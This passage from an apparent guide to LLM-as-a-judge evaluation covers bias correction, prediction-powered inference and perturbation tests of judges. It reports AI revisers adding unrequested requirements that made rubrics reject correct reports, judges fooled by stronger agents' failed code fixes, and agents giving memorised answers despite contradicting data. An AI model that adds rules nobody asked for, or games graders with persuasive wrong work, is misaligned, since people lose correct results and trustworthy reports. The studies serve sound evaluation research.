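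The builders correct the new score with the error rates they measured on version A and get (0.75 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or about 0.79. This is almost nine points too high, compared with five for the raw score. The extra false passes added six points to the reported rate, and dividing by 0.7 increased that error to 8.6 points. With version B's own error rates, the correction gives the true pass rate, 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70.

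Lee and colleagues point out that the correction still works if the pass rate changes between the calibration set and the test set. This holds, and old labels can be reused, only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested whether they do, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that has agents try to fix real software bugs and checks each fix with the project's own tests. Three judges read fixes from 35 agents for the same 250 bugs. All the agents used the same family of scaffold, mostly with different models. The stronger an agent was, the larger the share of its failed fixes the judges accepted. On the same bugs, false-pass rates were 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judge running on GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the failed fixes from one agent and 69% from another.

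The study then took 20 pairs of older and newer versions and corrected each new version's score using the judge's error rates on the old one. With three judges, this gave 60 comparisons, and the correction made 59 of them less accurate. The average error in the comparison rose about fivefold, from 3.8 points to 19.5. Some of the increase was noise, because these judges had a typical J of only 0.19 to 0.38. In simulations where the judge treated every agent alike, the correction still raised the error, but only by a factor of 1.7. The rest of the increase seems to come from real differences in how the judges treated the versions.

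Faulty tests could produce the same pattern if strong agents wrote good fixes that the tests wrongly rejected. When another model, GPT-5.5, reviewed a sample of failed fixes that most of the judges had accepted, it disputed the test result for 23% of them. That share was no higher for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably aren't the main explanation, although no person has checked these reviews. The study also tested whether the agents' closing messages persuaded the judges. Showing the judges these messages changed the false-pass rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which was indistinguishable from no effect, so whatever misled the judges was in the code itself.

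Sensitivity can change too. In the retail part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the database showed that an agent built on GPT-4o had a success rate nine points lower than one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the GPT-6 Sol judge scored the GPT-4o agent almost 18 points higher. The shop's policy forbade agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent did this in every conversation, and the judge cited the rule in about a third of the conversations that it failed but the database counted as successes. The judge's objection was consistent with the written policy, but the judge was measuring something different from the benchmark.

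Reusing error rates can even reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (J = 0.38).

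Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A large difference shows that the models can't share error rates, but a small one isn't enough to show that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction put Gemma six to nine points behind, depending on the judge.

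The builders therefore have to label some of version B's outputs before they can correct its score. Lee and colleagues suggest a partial alternative, which is to sort outputs by a feature such as length, measure the judge's error rates within each group, and correct each group separately. If the judge passes more of version B's wrong answers only because they are longer, the old error rates may still hold within each length group. But each group needs enough labels, and the builders would have to guess which feature changes the judge's error rates.

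### Prediction-powered inference

If the builders are going to label a sample of each version anyway, they can use a simpler correction. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require estimates of sensitivity or specificity. The judge scores all the outputs, people label a random sample of them, and the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's on that sample becomes the correction:

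t = p + (y − p′)

Here p is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs, p′ is its pass rate on the labelled sample, and y is people's pass rate on that sample. Suppose people pass 70 of 100 randomly chosen outputs from version B and the judge passes 75 of the same 100. The builders subtract the five-point difference from the judge's overall pass rate of 75% and get 70%. They don't need to know that the extra false passes came from persuasive wrong answers.

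A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that sets how much the judge counts:

t = y + λ(p − p′)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only human labels. The method estimates the best λ from the data, so a poor judge has little influence.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with Rogan-Gladen in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, for large random samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that for pass/fail verdicts no standard estimator is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. They ran simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled 20 to 200. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++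 intervals.

Chen and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons (about 40 to 50 votes) and a judge's verdicts on the rest. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, out of a possible 100. The usual formula for the human votes alone gives intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have saved no labelling.

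Rogan-Gladen does better when the labelled outputs are not a random sample. SkillsMP advises collecting about 50 good and 50 bad outputs even if most outputs are good, because a random sample may contain too few bad ones to measure specificity. On such a set from version A, people pass 50% and the judge passes 55%. PPI would subtract the five-point difference from the judge's 69% pass rate and report 64%, although the true rate is 70%. Rogan-Gladen would give 70%, because the mix of good and bad outputs doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity.

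*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows this with its own method, which calibrates continuous scores instead of pass/fail verdicts and normally needs fewer labels than Rogan-Gladen. Good outputs made up about 51% of the test set. The method's estimate was 14 points too low when they made up 30% of the calibration set and 14 points too high when they made up 70%. Rogan-Gladen stayed within 0.7 points on average.

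Fiedler shows that if PPI++ reuses labels from an earlier version, it needs a weight of 1/J to remove the bias, and that PPI++ with this weight is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Needing fewer new labels therefore depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and any change in them is divided by J.

A team that can draw a random sample from each version should use PPI++. It can still give poor results when the judge is very weak. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true difference. Very small samples are also risky. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 labels per version, with 15 as the absolute minimum. If the judge happens to match all 30 human labels, PPI treats it as perfect and reports too narrow an interval. Arawjo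 suggests adding two imaginary disagreements per version, one false pass and one false failure, and disclosing them.

### When correcting makes the estimate worse

Correcting an estimate for bias adds random error, so the corrected estimate isn't always closer to the truth. Mean squared error includes both kinds of error, since it equals the squared bias plus the variance. According to Fiedler, the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 that a Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw score.

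This happens easily with judges. The table below gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for version A, calculated from the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues and in Chen and colleagues. The true pass rate is 70%, the judge scores 1,000 outputs, and people label another 100 chosen at random. The weak judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6.

| Method | Typical error with the shop's better judge | Typical error with the weak judge |
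|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 1.8 points | 9.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.2 points | 16.4 points |
| PPI | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |
| PPI++ | 3.4 points | 4.4 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |

With either judge, the Rogan-Gladen correction increases the error. Lee and colleagues show that a modest calibration set is enough to make the corrected estimate less biased than the raw score, about 30 labels for a judge with both rates at 0.6. This does not rule out a larger error, because their result does not cover variance.

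The raw score in the left column looks good only because the judge's errors nearly cancel at a pass rate of 70%. If the true rate fell to 40%, the raw score would be eight points too high, and scoring more outputs would not reduce that error. The builders need human labels to tell which situation they are in. Raw scores can also mislead when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge's kappa with people was 0.81, usually considered excellent, yet about 37% of significance tests on its raw scores found a difference that did not exist.

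The second reply is that the extra error comes mainly from dividing by J, which PPI++ avoids. In the table it beats the human labels alone with both judges, though only just with the weak one. Arawjo gives a formula, taken from earlier work, for how many human labels the combined estimate is worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of labels, N is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the better judge, ρ² is 0.48, so 100 labels are worth about 178. For the weak judge, ρ² is 0.08, so 100 labels are worth 108. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below about 0.2.

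The Rogan-Gladen correction is worth using in place of the labels alone only with a much better judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when it has lower variance than an estimate from the labels alone, assuming the judge can score unlimited outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the correction has lower variance for true pass rates between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, for those between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

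Judges save even less labelling when a team compares two versions, because both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The comparison depends on the tasks where their results differ, and judges were less accurate on those tasks in the coding experiments of *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. With test results for both versions on 80 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide. Adding the judge's verdicts through PPI++ narrowed it to 14.2 points.

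The paper also estimates that a team would have to label about 217 tasks without a judge, or 202 with a fairly good one, to detect a five-point difference between two versions on a 300-task benchmark if the versions' results differ on a quarter of the tasks. A team that has to label two-thirds of its benchmark anyway might reasonably label the rest and do without the judge.

### Keeping some labels out of the judge's development

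All these corrections assume that the judge's error rates on the labelled outputs also hold for outputs it has not seen. This assumption fails if the builders used the same labelled outputs to improve the judge. SkillsMP therefore divides about 100 labels into three parts. The training part, 10 to 20 clear cases, supplies examples for the judge's prompt. The builders use the development part, 40 to 45 outputs, to compare wordings of the prompt and study the judge's mistakes. They use the test part, also 40 to 45 outputs, only once, to measure the sensitivity and specificity for the correction.

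The training examples can't be part of the test because the judge has the answers in its prompt. The development part is also a problem. The judge never sees those labels, but the builders do, and they keep whichever wording matches them best. Suppose they try ten wordings on 20 incorrect outputs, and every wording has a true specificity of 80%. If the wordings make their mistakes independently, there is about an even chance that at least one will catch 19 or more of the 20. The builders would choose that wording and record a specificity of 95%. Correcting version A's score of 69% with this figure gives 75% instead of 70%.

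Real prompt wordings tend to share mistakes, which weakens the effect. But builders also adjust the prompt to fix the specific errors they have seen, which strengthens the effect. In one production system, a judge tuned to 80% agreement fell to 52% on the full set. PPI has the same weakness, because a judge fitted to the labelled outputs will differ less from people on those outputs than on the rest. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments, such as looking over the disagreements and rewording the prompt, to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

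If the builders revise the judge because it did badly on the final part, that part becomes development data, and they need new labels for the next test.

Splitting the labels makes each estimate less precise. If the final part has 20 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, the Rogan-Gladen margin for version A is about 16 points, compared with about 10 if all 100 labels were used for the correction. The builders can keep the training and development parts when they move to version B, since they use those only to write the judge's prompt. The final part has to come from version B's outputs, and for PPI it also has to be a random sample of them.

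## Testing judges with deliberately altered inputs

Human labels take time to collect, and a good system produces few bad outputs to label. Builders can avoid both problems by making test items whose correct verdict they already know. If the shop's assistant correctly tells a customer that she will receive $60, a builder can change the figure to $600. A judge that passed the original reply should fail the altered one. Other changes, such as giving the customer a different name, should not change the verdict.

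The simplest altered input is an empty answer. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents summarise medical evidence, sent its judge every criterion with an empty answer, so every verdict should have been "not met". On 14 of 30 items, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal and applied the penalty for refusing to answer. After the researchers reworded the penalty to require an explicit refusal, the judge got all 745 criteria right. A judge that always answers "not met" would also pass this check, so builders also need some altered inputs for which the correct verdict is "met".

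### Reversing the rubric

Builders can also keep the answer and change the rubric. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They first trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%. The judge might have been reacting to the wording of the criteria and ignoring the answers, or some criteria might have been harder to meet.

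To separate these explanations, they sampled 1,000 conversations and had a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged the same answers, written by two other small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, against both versions. An answer that meets a criterion can't also meet its opposite, so the verdict should always flip. It flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% of the pairs with Llama's, compared with the 50% expected if each verdict were decided by a coin toss.

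In nearly all the failures, the judge answered "not met" to both versions of the criterion. This happened in 82.4% of Gemma's pairs and 64.7% of Llama's, while the judge answered "met" to both in only 0.8% and 3.1%. The judge may have leaned towards "not met", or some of the reversed criteria may not have been true opposites. Under HealthBench's standard grading prompt, which *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reproduces, the judge should accept a criterion only if every part of it is met. If a criterion requires the correct drug class and the correct dose, and the reversed version requires a wrong class and a wrong dose, an answer with the right class and no dose meets neither, so "not met" is correct both times. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed rubrics by hand but don't report how many they rejected.

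Reversing a criterion also tends to introduce a "not", which can confuse even a judge that has understood the answer. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), one judge correctly explained how an answer had failed a negated HealthBench criterion and then returned the opposite verdict. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) found a similar mistake in Korean customer-support dialogues, where judges applied the same rule less reliably when it was worded negatively. That study's test needs no reference labels, because if a judge gives different verdicts for two wordings that mean the same thing, one verdict must be wrong. A judge that changes its verdict on 10% of such pairs is therefore wrong on at least 5% of its verdicts.

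Bagaria and colleagues also ran a second test that avoids the problem of false opposites. They kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it, and again checked the results by hand. The judge's verdicts on the 493 valid pairs were:

| Answer written to meet the criterion | Answer written to violate it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | Judge: not met | 186 |
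| Judge: met | Judge: met | 107 |
| Judge: not met | Judge: not met | 112 |
| Judge: not met | Judge: met | 88 |

The judge graded both answers correctly only in the first row, which covers 37.7% of the pairs. It accepted 293 of the 493 good answers and rejected 298 of the 493 bad ones, so its sensitivity was about 59% and its specificity about 60%, giving a J of only 0.20. These results are better evidence that the judge is weak than those from the reversed rubrics, although some of the answers Mistral-7B generated may not have been good or bad as intended.

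Bagaria and colleagues write that model capacity is not the problem, but they tested only one judge, a very small one. Newer judges do respond to rule changes. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, its judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts. At least 99% of these changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", the correct direction. Moving the exceptions elsewhere in the policy also changed some verdicts, though it should have changed none.

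Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed only the numbers on a rating scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst. Once the scores are converted back, each answer should have the same rating as before. They also ran each judge twice on the normal scale, because a judge's ratings can vary even when nothing has changed. On a set of summaries, GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B each kept about 81% of their ratings under the reversed scale. When the normal scale was repeated, Gemma kept 97.7% and GPT-5.4 kept 86.2%, so the reversal lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about four for GPT-5.4. The four-point drop could be chance, but on a ten-point scale GPT-5.4's drop was about 16 points.

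None of these studies reversed the meaning of a rubric for a frontier judge, so we can't assume the 16.8% and 32.2% figures apply to one. A team can easily run the test on its own judge if it uses criteria with a single part. "The reply states the refund amount" and "The reply does not state the refund amount" are opposites, so every reply meets exactly one of them. Running the judge twice on the original criterion would show how often its verdict changes by chance.

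### Changing the evidence

A judge can follow its rubric and still reward the wrong behaviour if its reference label no longer fits the input. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this on AI scientists, agents that analyse data and report a conclusion. Most of their evidence comes from 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question they edited the data in three ways. One only shuffled and renamed things, one removed the evidence for the correct answer, and one, the flip, made the data support a different option. They checked that each edit had worked by recomputing a statistic chosen in advance.

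One benchmark question asks which gene identifies the endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and another answer option, PAX7, in every cell, so that the data pointed to PAX7. Of sixteen runs by six agents, eleven still answered PECAM1 and received full marks from the benchmark, while five switched to PAX7 and received none.

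Across all 18 questions, agents built on Claude models were 95% accurate on the original data and 83% accurate with no data. When the data were flipped, they gave the answer that the flipped data supported in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. In most runs where they kept the old answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict with well-known biology, which a scientist might reasonably cite as a reason to distrust the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that matched the flipped data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data but often relied on what they already knew.

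Zhang and Li then asked whether evaluators reward an agent for following the flip. They measured this with the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one run that followed the flip and one that didn't. The AUC is the probability that the evaluator gives the first run the higher score, counting a tie as half:

AUC = P(follower scores higher) + ½ · P(tie)

An AUC of 1 means the evaluator always prefers the run that followed the evidence, 0.5 means it has no preference, and 0 means it always prefers the other run.

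The benchmark's AUC was only 0.11 because its answer key is fixed. A run that follows the flip gives an answer that is wrong under the key, so it scores zero. Of the Claude runs that didn't follow the flip, about 77% kept the old answer and got full marks. The rest mostly chose a third option and also scored zero. AUC counts a tie as half, so the remaining 23% would give about 0.12, close to the measured 0.11.

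Language-model judges did no better. Claude Opus 5.5 had an AUC of 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol had an AUC of 0.10, even though both could read a condensed record of the analysis. Zhang and Li had given them the original key, as a benchmark would, and had not told them about the edits. The two judges' scores agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.91), so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

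Judges that followed a key the researchers had made wrong did their job if the score is meant only to show how often agents give the known answer. But people also use such scores to claim that agents can draw conclusions from data, and matching the key can't support that claim when an agent can reach the same answer from memory.

Zhang and Li then told the judges to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis did not support, even if it matched the reference. This raised the AUC to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.6-Sol, and changed little about how the judges responded to the harmless edits. In one case where the researchers had removed the relevant cells, three agents noticed the gap but gave the expected answer anyway. Opus had scored each of them 7 out of 10 under the original prompt and gave each a 3 under the new one. The new prompt did not fully solve the problem of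 missing evidence, and no person checked the judges' grades.

In another repair, Zhang and Li changed the task by adding the option "The provided data are insufficient". With the evidence removed, this option cut the share of credit that the Claude agents earned for the old answer from 77% to 31%. The agents never chose it when the data were intact. It helped much less with flipped evidence, where the data did support an answer.

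The edited files must not contain clues that they were changed. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so Zhang and Li passed every version, including the original, through the same program. The shop's builders could run a similar test by changing the kettle's purchase date from twelve days ago to forty days ago. They would also have to update the reference label, because the correct outcome would then be a refusal.

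### Planting errors

Builders can also plant a known error in a document and see whether a judge finds it. This matters for judges that check long reports, which people can't review in large numbers. Project APE at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a benchmark for choosing a model to check them. The benchmark is built around a list of error types called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and measures recall, the share of known errors that a checker finds.

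When a paper contained a single known error, the first reasoning models, released about eighteen months before the study, found it around 30% of the time. The best models found about 83% of these errors by February 2026, and OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper had several, as real papers often do. Their stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reader.

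Researchers make such errors in several ways. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) started with consistent financial statements from 43 large companies, raised or lowered one figure by 0.5% to 20%, and recorded the change. *ScientistCrew* (2026) edited the text of a finished paper, swapping citations so that sentences cited papers that didn't support them and changing "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate". It never altered a number, so even a perfect result would not show that a checker can spot a wrong number. To work on a larger scale, *FLAWS* (2025) had language models insert 713 errors that undermined the main claims of peer-reviewed papers.

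Planted errors can be unrealistically easy to find. In Panda's test, one model caught every error when the statements showed exact figures but only 79% when they showed rounded ones, as real statements usually do.

A checker can also achieve high recall without any skill by flagging every document. Panda therefore included the 43 original statements as controls. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the models flagged 95% to 100% of these, and in one run the model flagged none. The prompt was a checklist of relationships to examine, and different instructions might have produced fewer false alarms.

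*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) found a similar trade-off with newer models. It planted 65 defects in scientific code, such as confusing degrees with radians, and added 69 control changes with no planted defect. GPT-5.6-Sol, apparently the same model that reached 99% on CRED, caught 46 of the 47 defects that reached it but also rejected 40 of the 69 controls. Most of its objections to the controls identified real weaknesses, though, so someone has to read the objections to know how many were false alarms. It also helps to check that the model found the planted defect and not another problem, as it did in 44 of the 46 cases.

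Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert assess whether a checker's findings were valid, but for an earlier model than the one with 99% recall. Their AI checker later reported at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 papers, according to an *Economist* article quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. The share of papers that truly have a severe error depends on how often the checker raises false alarms. If it catches 99% of papers with a severe error and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the Rogan-Gladen formula puts the true share at about 84%. If it wrongly flags half of the others, the true share is about 70%.

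Recall on planted errors is an even weaker guide to how well a judge catches errors that nobody thought to plant. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published theory papers with real errors. None of the models located an error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). Four papers is a very small sample, and the test came out before Codex 5.6 Sol's result. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 91 errors that led to corrections or retractions, and the best model found about a fifth of them. Today's models would probably do much better, but only a test on real errors can show how much. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports the share of correct outputs passed, the share of flawed outputs caught, and a separate catch rate for mistakes that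 nobody planted.

The shop's builders can plant copies of mistakes they have already seen in real conversations, and keep the unaltered replies as controls. But they should not use the judge's catch rate on planted errors as its specificity when they correct a pass rate. Suppose the judge catches 95% of the planted errors but only 60% of version B's mistakes, which are more persuasive. If version B's raw pass rate is 75% and its true pass rate is 70%, correcting the raw rate with the 95% figure gives 82%.

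## Revising rubrics without human labels

A judge that misses planted errors may need a better rubric. A language model can review and rewrite a rubric in minutes, so the shop's builders could ask for a new version every week. They would still need to check whether the new version is better, and human labels are expensive. In October 2026, two studies tested what happens when models revise rubrics without human labels.

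### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

When several judges apply the same rubric and disagree, the wording may be unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment* used such disagreements to decide what to rewrite. The researchers split each rubric into clauses and had five judges mark sample outputs as pass or fail on every clause. A clause's disagreement rate was the share of the ten possible pairs of judges whose verdicts differed. For each quality being rated, Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of the clauses and never more than five. Its input included the outputs the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons. The researchers used no human labels to choose or edit clauses.

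Because almost any rewrite might make a rubric clearer, the researchers had Opus rewrite the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, under the same instructions as a control. The five judges (three Claude models and two small models from OpenAI and Google) then scored news summaries, health conversations and chatbot dialogue that people had already rated. The researchers fixed their hypotheses beforehand and recorded the date of each later change to the plan.

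On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two graders. With the control edits it was 0.572, so targeting the disputed clauses made the judges more consistent. But their agreement with the human experts did not improve. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two graders rank the same items, went from 0.501 to 0.494, well within the margin of error. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to count as an effect. The health conversations were a weak test, because the edited clauses applied to only 15% of the items.

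A rubric edit can make judges agree more without making them right more often. In the shop example, one clause requires the reply to say when the refund will arrive, and ten replies say "in a few days". Three of the five judges pass these replies and two fail them, so six of the ten pairs of judges disagree. The editor then adds that an approximate time is enough, and all five judges pass them. The shop's staff fail such replies, because customers without a date write in again, so two judges matched the staff before the edit and none do after it. If the editor had required a date instead, the judges would have agreed just as well and all five would have matched the staff.

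Disagreement can therefore locate an ambiguous clause, but it can't show which reading the shop wants. The study recommends choosing the reading by checking a few human labels or the instructions the human raters originally followed.

### How a revised rubric became too strict

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* gave the reviser more freedom. The main task was to grade reports on the security of 12 invented cloud computing systems. The researchers wrote 36 correct reports and 72 flawed ones. Twelve of the flawed reports omitted a real weakness that the rubric's author had not planned for and the revisers never saw. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered yes/no questions about each report and passed it only if every answer was yes.

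The hand-written rubric had six checks per system. It passed 97.2% of the correct reports and caught 83.3% of the flawed ones, but none of the 12 with unplanned flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the rubric four times, looking for ambiguous checks, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. In two separate runs, the rubric then passed 5.6% and 11.1% of the correct reports, but caught as many as 91.7% of the reports with unplanned flaws.

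In the run where the catch rate rose to 91.7%, the rubric also failed 94.4% of the correct reports. Youden's index (J) fell from 0.81 to 0.04, so the rubric barely distinguished good reports from bad ones.

Most of the additions required advice on how to fix the problems, which the task had not asked for. The original checks contained one such requirement across the 12 systems, and Opus's final version contained 13. For one system, where anyone could read the payroll files, the revised rubric required this advice and two other things. The report had to mention that logging was off on a second storage account, and it had to name at least one minor gap, such as missing resource locks. All three correct reports failed all three checks. The report with the unplanned flaw failed them too, so the rubric rejected it even though no check covered the weakness it had left out.

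Small errors also add up when a report has to pass every check, even if no single check looks especially bad. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and these errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten.

### Why model-written tests missed the fault

Testing a rubric on sample reports does not always reveal its errors. The researchers tried it with a rubric that Opus had written from scratch, which passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The model wrote its own test reports and said which should pass, a judge graded them, and the model revised the rubric wherever the two disagreed. The model and the judge agreed on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports in every round, and after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports.

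The rubric unnecessarily required reports to include advice on repairs. The test reports that the model meant to pass met this requirement because the model had written them to include such advice, which reflected the same mistaken idea of a good report as the rubric.

The researchers then showed Opus 36 labelled reports from four of the systems, with the judge's answers beside them. The judge had failed some reports that were labelled correct but contained no advice. Opus made the advice optional and added an open check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. This single revision raised the share of correct reports that passed to between 81% and 83%, and the judge missed nothing it had caught before. For the eight systems whose labels Opus had not seen, the share was 75%. With the new rubric, the judge also caught all 12 unplanned flaws.

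Further reviews without labels undid much of this. The table shows the results after four rounds from each starting rubric.

| Reviser | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Rubric revised with labels: unplanned flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting rubric) | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, same number of checks | 72.2% | 16.7% |
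| Opus, deleting or merging only | 100% | 100% |

Opus deleted the open check for nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". Sonnet replaced it with a list of known items, which could not catch any other omission. Haiku kept it, but for several systems added a note that the inventory contained no further weakness. The developers in the EvalGen study changed their criteria because of outputs they had read, whereas these models had no reports to read.

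The same thing happened with labels from independent annotators. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that should stay faithful to a source text, labelled examples raised the pass rate for faithful answers from 42.9% to 71.4%. One round of review without labels cut it to 46.4%. Opus had removed an exemption for small slips in minor details, although the annotators had accepted such slips.

All the revisers were Claude models, and other models might add different requirements. The researchers also chose the standard for the security reports. A security team might want advice on repairs, in which case some of Opus's additions would be improvements. The researchers told Opus in the prompt that incomplete reports should fail, but not that advice was optional. Writing the standard into the prompt might have prevented some of the damage.

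### Tracing a verdict to single checks

When a report fails several checks, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among them, because counting failures does not show which checks the rubric needs. The Shapley value is a method from game theory for sharing a result among the members of a team. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join.

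Here the members are the checks. If they join the rubric one at a time, the verdict changes from pass to fail when the first check with a "no" answer joins. With two such checks, each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the responsibility. In general, if the judge answered no to |F| checks, the share of check j is

φⱼ = 1/|F| if the judge answered no to check j, and 0 otherwise.

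Suppose the shop's rubric has two checks. Check A asks whether the reply states the correct refund amount, and check B asks whether it suggests another product. The judge fails three replies:

| Reply | Human label | Checks answered no | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incorrect | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Incorrect | A and B | ½ | ½ |
| 3 | Correct | B | 0 | 1 |

A check gets credit for its share in failing an incorrect reply and blame for its share in failing a correct one. Check A has 1.5 units of credit and no blame, while B has 0.5 units of credit and 1 of blame. Deleting A would let reply 1, which is incorrect, pass because no other check catches it. Deleting B would let reply 3, which is correct, pass, and reply 2 would still fail because of A. The calculation needs only the judge's saved answers and one pass/fail label per reply.

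The researchers applied this to the 186 checks that the revisers had deleted. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch a particular flawed report, and only two received any blame for failing correct reports. The revisers had mostly removed useful checks and kept the ones that failed correct reports.

A team can use these shares to decide which revisions to accept, keeping any check that is the only one to catch a flaw and rejecting new checks that have a share of the blame. This rule failed to protect the open check because each system had only one report with an unplanned flaw, and the researchers withheld that report's label when they scored it. They added a second rule that barred revisers from changing checks that came from people or from labelled examples. With both rules, nine of the ten runs in which revisers could add requirements stayed within five points of their starting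 quality. On a dataset of conversation summaries, the rules recovered only about half of the loss.

### Revisions that did help

Other studies have improved rubrics without human labels by showing the model sample answers. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the answer pairs in JudgeBench. It picked the correct answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the question alone. When it also saw eight sample answers while writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

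A further procedure raised accuracy to 73.3%. It split any criterion that more than two of the sample answers met, since such a criterion does little to distinguish them. It also removed duplicates and criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The procedure required no human labels, but it relied on knowing which model was stronger.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had a model attack its own rubrics. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if a rubric's only criterion is naming the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia would get full marks. A separate judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a quality check confirms the defect. The model then revises the rubric, and the new version replaces the old one only if it lowers the answer's score and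 passes a review.

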